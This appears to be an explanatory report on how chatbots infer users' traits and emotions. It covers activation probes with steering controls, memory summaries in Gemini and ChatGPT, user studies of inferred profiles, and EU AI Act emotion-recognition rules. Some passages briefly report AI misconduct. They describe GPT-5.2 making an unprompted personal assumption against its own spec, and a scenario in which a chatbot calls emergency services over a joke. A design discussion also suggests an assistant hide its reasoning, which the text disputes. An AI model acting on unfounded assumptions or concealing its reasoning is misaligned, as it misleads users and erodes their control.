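Their instrument is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as its input. While the model processes a conversation, its activity at any point is a long list of numbers, **x**. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(attribute) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**x** + *b*)))

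Here **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Researchers run the model on conversations whose users have known attributes and adjust both until the probabilities match those attributes. If the probe then identifies the attribute correctly in new conversations, the model's activity must contain information about it.

It doesn't follow that the model uses that information. A probe might pick up a trace of the user's age that has no effect on the reply. The dashboard's controls help to answer this, because they change the activity directly. Adding a multiple of the weights to the activity gives

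**x**′ = **x** + α**w**

where α sets the size of the change. This raises the probe's score for the attribute by α times the squared length of **w**. If the chatbot then answers as though it were talking to someone older, the change has altered more than the display. Users can therefore correct a wrong reading by moving a control, without arguing with the chatbot in words.

Nineteen people tried the system. After six turns of conversation, its readings were right 78% of the time on average, but less often for women. Participants liked being able to see the readings, which helped them notice biased behaviour and made them feel more in control. Some were also uncomfortable with what they saw or worried about their privacy.

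An accuracy of 78% is impressive for a few lines of chat, but it still leaves many errors to correct. If a dashboard showed four attributes, each right 78% of the time and with independent errors, about 63% of users would see at least one mistake. Without the dashboard, those users might get advice meant for someone else and never find out why.

The readings on the TalkTuner dashboard change as the conversation goes on, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard. "Hi, how are you?" can move the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to "older adult". Seeing these jumps shows users how little evidence an estimate rests on, which they couldn't tell from a single label such as "older adult".

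All four attributes are demographic, and the method may not work as well for mental states. A person's age is a matter of record, so researchers can label training conversations correctly. To train a probe for sadness, they would need to know which users were sad. If they used observers' labels, the probe would learn what looks like sadness to an observer, as emotion classifiers do, and the judgment shown on the dashboard would seem more authoritative because it came from inside the model. Probes trained on users' own reports would be better, though they would inherit the biases of self-report.

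### Memory controls in current assistants

Commercial assistants mostly show users something simpler, a written summary of what the system remembers. Google began rolling one out for Gemini in November 2026. Users can see, edit and delete what the chatbot remembers about them (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). The feature is officially for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, though *Android Authority* found that it also worked in a browser on a free account elsewhere. Editing the summary is one way for users to shape the chatbot's responses (Campbell, 2026, *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*).

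ChatGPT's memory improved in 2026 but became harder to inspect fully. In June, OpenAI introduced a new version of Dreaming, its system for updating memories over time so that they stay relevant. Paying users in the United States would get it first (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*), followed by free users, who stood to gain the most (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, warned that the resulting profile includes things the user never typed and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it.

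OpenAI's help pages support this, calling the memory summary a "high-level view" that doesn't necessarily include every detail or source ChatGPT can use. The controls therefore show some inferences alongside stated facts, namely those the system has written into the summary. But the controls that Keverenge describes for Gemini, and those on OpenAI's help pages, are for viewing, changing and removing entries, not for telling whether an entry such as "Prefers gentle feedback" is a guess or something the user said.

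Deleting an entry may not stop the system from making the same inference again. OpenAI distinguishes saved memories, which stay until the user deletes them, from details that ChatGPT draws from past chats, which can change over time. Deleting a chat does not delete any memory saved from it. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in the history. A user who deletes "is anxious about work" but keeps the conversations that prompted it could later find a similar entry, because the system would be interpreting the same evidence in the same way. A more durable correction would store the user's denial alongside the evidence so that the system considers both next time.

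Memory controls also don't cover inferences that a chatbot uses in a single reply and never stores. When GPT-5.2 told someone who asked about dating that they were "not broken", the wording made the assumption plain, but it may not have been stored. An assumption that changes only what the chatbot recommends is harder to catch, because it may not appear in either the reply or the summary.

### What people object to when they can look

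*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* describes a tool that gives people a much fuller view of what has been inferred about them than commercial products do. The tool takes a person's exported ChatGPT history, extracts facts, draws inferences from those facts and links each inference to the messages behind it. In the paper's example, a woman wants help editing a sick-leave note to her manager and says she can still send a client handoff that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel work pressure while sick.

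Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They judged 77% accurate, rated their comfort 4 out of 5 on average, and were more curious than upset. Yet 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.7, and averaged 4.8 for those that were neither.

Twenty-two inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and the participants' explanations show how such errors arise. One person had pasted in a job description, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had brainstormed for a class called acting for business, and the tool inferred that they were interested in acting. A third objected that the tool had treated a single request as a habit: "Like, I only asked you one time." These people could explain the mistakes because they could see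 the messages behind them. A user who can't see those messages can say only that an inference is wrong, which doesn't help the system avoid the next error.

Another 15 inferences were accurate but still unwelcome, often because they concerned sensitive subjects, so correcting them would not help. The paper proposes letting users restrict who can use an accurate inference and letting inferences expire when they depend on a temporary situation. It also suggests letting users accept or reject a new inference before the system relies on it, though frequent requests would soon become a chore.

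The 77% is not an estimate of how accurate ChatGPT's own inferences are, because the tool only approximates what a commercial system might infer. Also, participants chose half of the inferences because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest because they were sensitive. Finally, participants rated accuracy after reading the inference, and a label can change what people report about themselves.

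### The costs of showing a guess

One participant in that study, told that she might be socially isolated, exclaimed, "Oh, my God, it knows." She may well have been isolated, but someone who had merely had a quiet month could respond the same way to a wrong guess, and her agreement would look like confirmation. A display meant to expose errors can therefore make some of them harder to find.

Designers can reduce the risk by having the robot show what it observed ("You paused before answering on three mornings") and ask what was going on before it reveals its guess. This gives users a chance to form their own account first. It is slower and would be excessive for a guess about musical taste, but it seems worthwhile for a claim about someone's fears. Showing several explanations with their probabilities might also help, although each one can still influence the user's account.

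People may also correct an inference that was right. In *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model*, a master's thesis at the University of Birmingham, Britland tested whether students would fix errors planted in an editable model of their knowledge. Twenty students answered questions about the programming language C. Without telling them, the program then changed one entry to attribute a misconception they had not shown and another to attribute knowledge they had not shown. Fifteen students corrected the misconception entry at least partly, eight of them completely, but none corrected the knowledge entry.

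Vanity could explain why students left the flattering errors alone, and it fits the other edits, since 15 students changed their models to look like those of stronger learners. But the models also contained information about C. A student who read "You believe X", where X is true, may have realised that X is true and come to believe it. The planted error would then have become accurate, and leaving it alone would have been reasonable. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, designers can't assume that users will correct flattering errors as readily as unflattering ones. If a chatbot wrongly records someone as calm and self-aware, that person may never correct it.

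Users' trust in a system is a poor guide to how much control they should have. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could see its assessment but not change it. Britland notes that some students in earlier research regarded editing as cheating. An uneditable assessment may look more objective, like an exam mark, without being more accurate.

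Suppose a system estimates an 80% probability that a user is anxious, and she deletes "anxious" from her profile. If 30% of anxious people and 95% of other people would delete the entry, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 56%. With these invented figures, anxiety is still slightly more likely than not. Overruling her on that basis would defeat the purpose of letting her edit the profile, but discarding the estimate could be a mistake if her safety depended on it.

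Mr Collins, a language tutor that Bull and Pain described in 1995, kept its own assessment separate from the student's and retained both if they couldn't agree after discussion. A chatbot could do the same and base how it talks to the user on her version, since a mistake about that would mostly affect her. OpenAI already treats some safety uses separately. Turning off memory or personalisation in ChatGPT doesn't disable limited uses of context in what OpenAI calls rare, high-risk situations. There is a good case for that exception because missing a crisis can do serious harm, but it means that the user's memory settings don't control some of the most serious uses of the information the system holds about her.

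Showing users what has been inferred also creates a privacy risk. A page of someone's supposed insecurities is more useful to a jealous partner or a thief than two years of chat logs, and links to the original messages make it more useful still. Hiding the page would protect the user from people who borrow her phone, but so would an extra password, and neither would protect her from the company or anyone it shares the inferences with. That would require limits on what companies do with the inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, participants rated their comfort with the AI platform using an inference at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf.

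### What practitioners would build

People who make AI products ran into the same difficulties when they tried to design systems that infer mental states. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired 26 practitioners in the United States, usually an engineer or scientist with a designer or user researcher, and gave each pair a choice of scenarios in which an AI misreads someone. In one, three friends plan a holiday and an assistant books it while one of them, Lily, stays quiet. In another, a tired man jokes "Kill me now!!" to his companion chatbot, which calls the emergency services.

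Most of the designs were cautious. Three of the pairs who worked on the holiday scenario had the assistant suggest other dates or itineraries instead of booking, and designs across all the scenarios commonly asked for confirmation before acting. Two pairs designed a home assistant that switched itself off when it inferred that its user wanted quiet. Several practitioners doubted that such systems could ever infer mental states accurately. One pair pointed out that a mother who shouts when her son breaks her best china may be both upset about the china and angry with herself, so even a correct label could be incomplete.

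The practitioners usually responded to weak evidence by collecting more of it. Their designs typically combined two to five kinds of data, including facial expressions, heart rate, health records and social media. One practitioner worried that there was no way to tell the assistant when to stop. Another asked of the people being monitored, "do the people want to be seen?" More data could improve the inferences, but the exercise gave the practitioners little reason to consider inferring less, because the researchers had asked for a storyboard in which the AI infers the correct mental state and acts on it.

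The sharpest problem arose in a design that used Lily's medical information to infer why she was reluctant. If the assistant proposes a gentler itinerary and explains why, it reveals her pain to her friends, but if it gives some other reason, it is lying. One of the pair concluded, "So it has to hide this decision making process." That doesn't quite follow, because the assistant could show the inference to Lily alone and let her decide what the others hear, or it could offer everyone a choice of itineraries without explaining anyone's preferences. It can't, however, keep her secret while giving the whole group a full explanation.

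Wang and colleagues favour smaller steps. A phone that detects repeated shaking might infer frustration, ask whether the user needs help, and learn from the answer. This uses signals the phone already has, and the question lets the user know that the phone has detected something. Many of the practitioners said their current products don't take users' mental states into account at all, so these are ideas for future designs.

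### What developers tell their models

Developers can also instruct a model to assume less. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has instructed them to avoid "unprompted personal comments" and assumptions about a user's personality or emotional state, even positive ones. A model may acknowledge what a user has openly shared, for instance by offering condolences after a death. This guidance was already in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, but the model still clearly breached it in its remark to the person who couldn't find love in San Francisco.

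Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats this as a question of helpfulness. It lists "assuming bad intent on thin evidence" among the faults of an over-cautious model, warns against unfounded assumptions about a user's age, and asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". But it also asks Claude to attend to people's deeper goals and wellbeing, which requires inferring things they haven't said. It leaves the model to judge how much evidence is enough.

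Users can at least quote these documents when they complain. But the documents don't show what a model has inferred in a particular conversation, so they can't replace a record that the user can inspect.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act goes further and, since 2 February 2025, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the ban to recruitment as well, including software that scores the enthusiasm in a job applicant's face. They also interpret the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't justify general stress monitoring or burnout detection as a health measure.

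Emotion recognition is generally legal outside workplaces and schools, but since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses such a system to inform the people exposed to it. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt. The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which adds duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to start on the same day, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027.

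The Act leaves a large gap for text because its definition of emotion recognition covers only biometric data. The wording of the ban doesn't include that limit and refers simply to systems that infer emotions, but the Commission interprets the ban as if it did. Under its guidelines, sentiment analysis of written text falls outside the ban, while inferring emotions from how a person types can fall inside it. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a broader view. The table applies the Commission's interpretation to some typical cases.

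| System | Banned? | Must people be told under the Act's emotion recognition rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Infers anger from a call-centre worker's voice | Yes | – |
| Infers anger from a customer's voice | No | Yes |
| Infers stress from the rhythm of an employee's typing | Yes | – |
| Scores the anger in an employee's written messages | No | No |
| Infers loneliness from what a user tells a chatbot in writing | No | No |

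The distinction makes some sense for privacy, since people choose their words more deliberately than they control their faces, but it makes less sense as protection against error. Language models often assign emotions that the writer of a post didn't choose, so a wrong label can harm an employee whose messages are scored for anger just as it can harm a colleague whose phone calls are scored. The Act separately bans systems that use biometric data to deduce someone's political opinions or religious beliefs, but the ban doesn't cover guesses based only on the content of their writing. General data protection law still applies to these uses.

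Even where the duty to inform applies, it only requires telling people that the system is in use, not what it has inferred about them. A shop could comply by posting a sign that says its cameras analyse customers' emotions. A customer who reads the sign knows that a system is analysing her mood, which the user of the medication robot didn't know, but she still can't tell whether it has classified her as angry.
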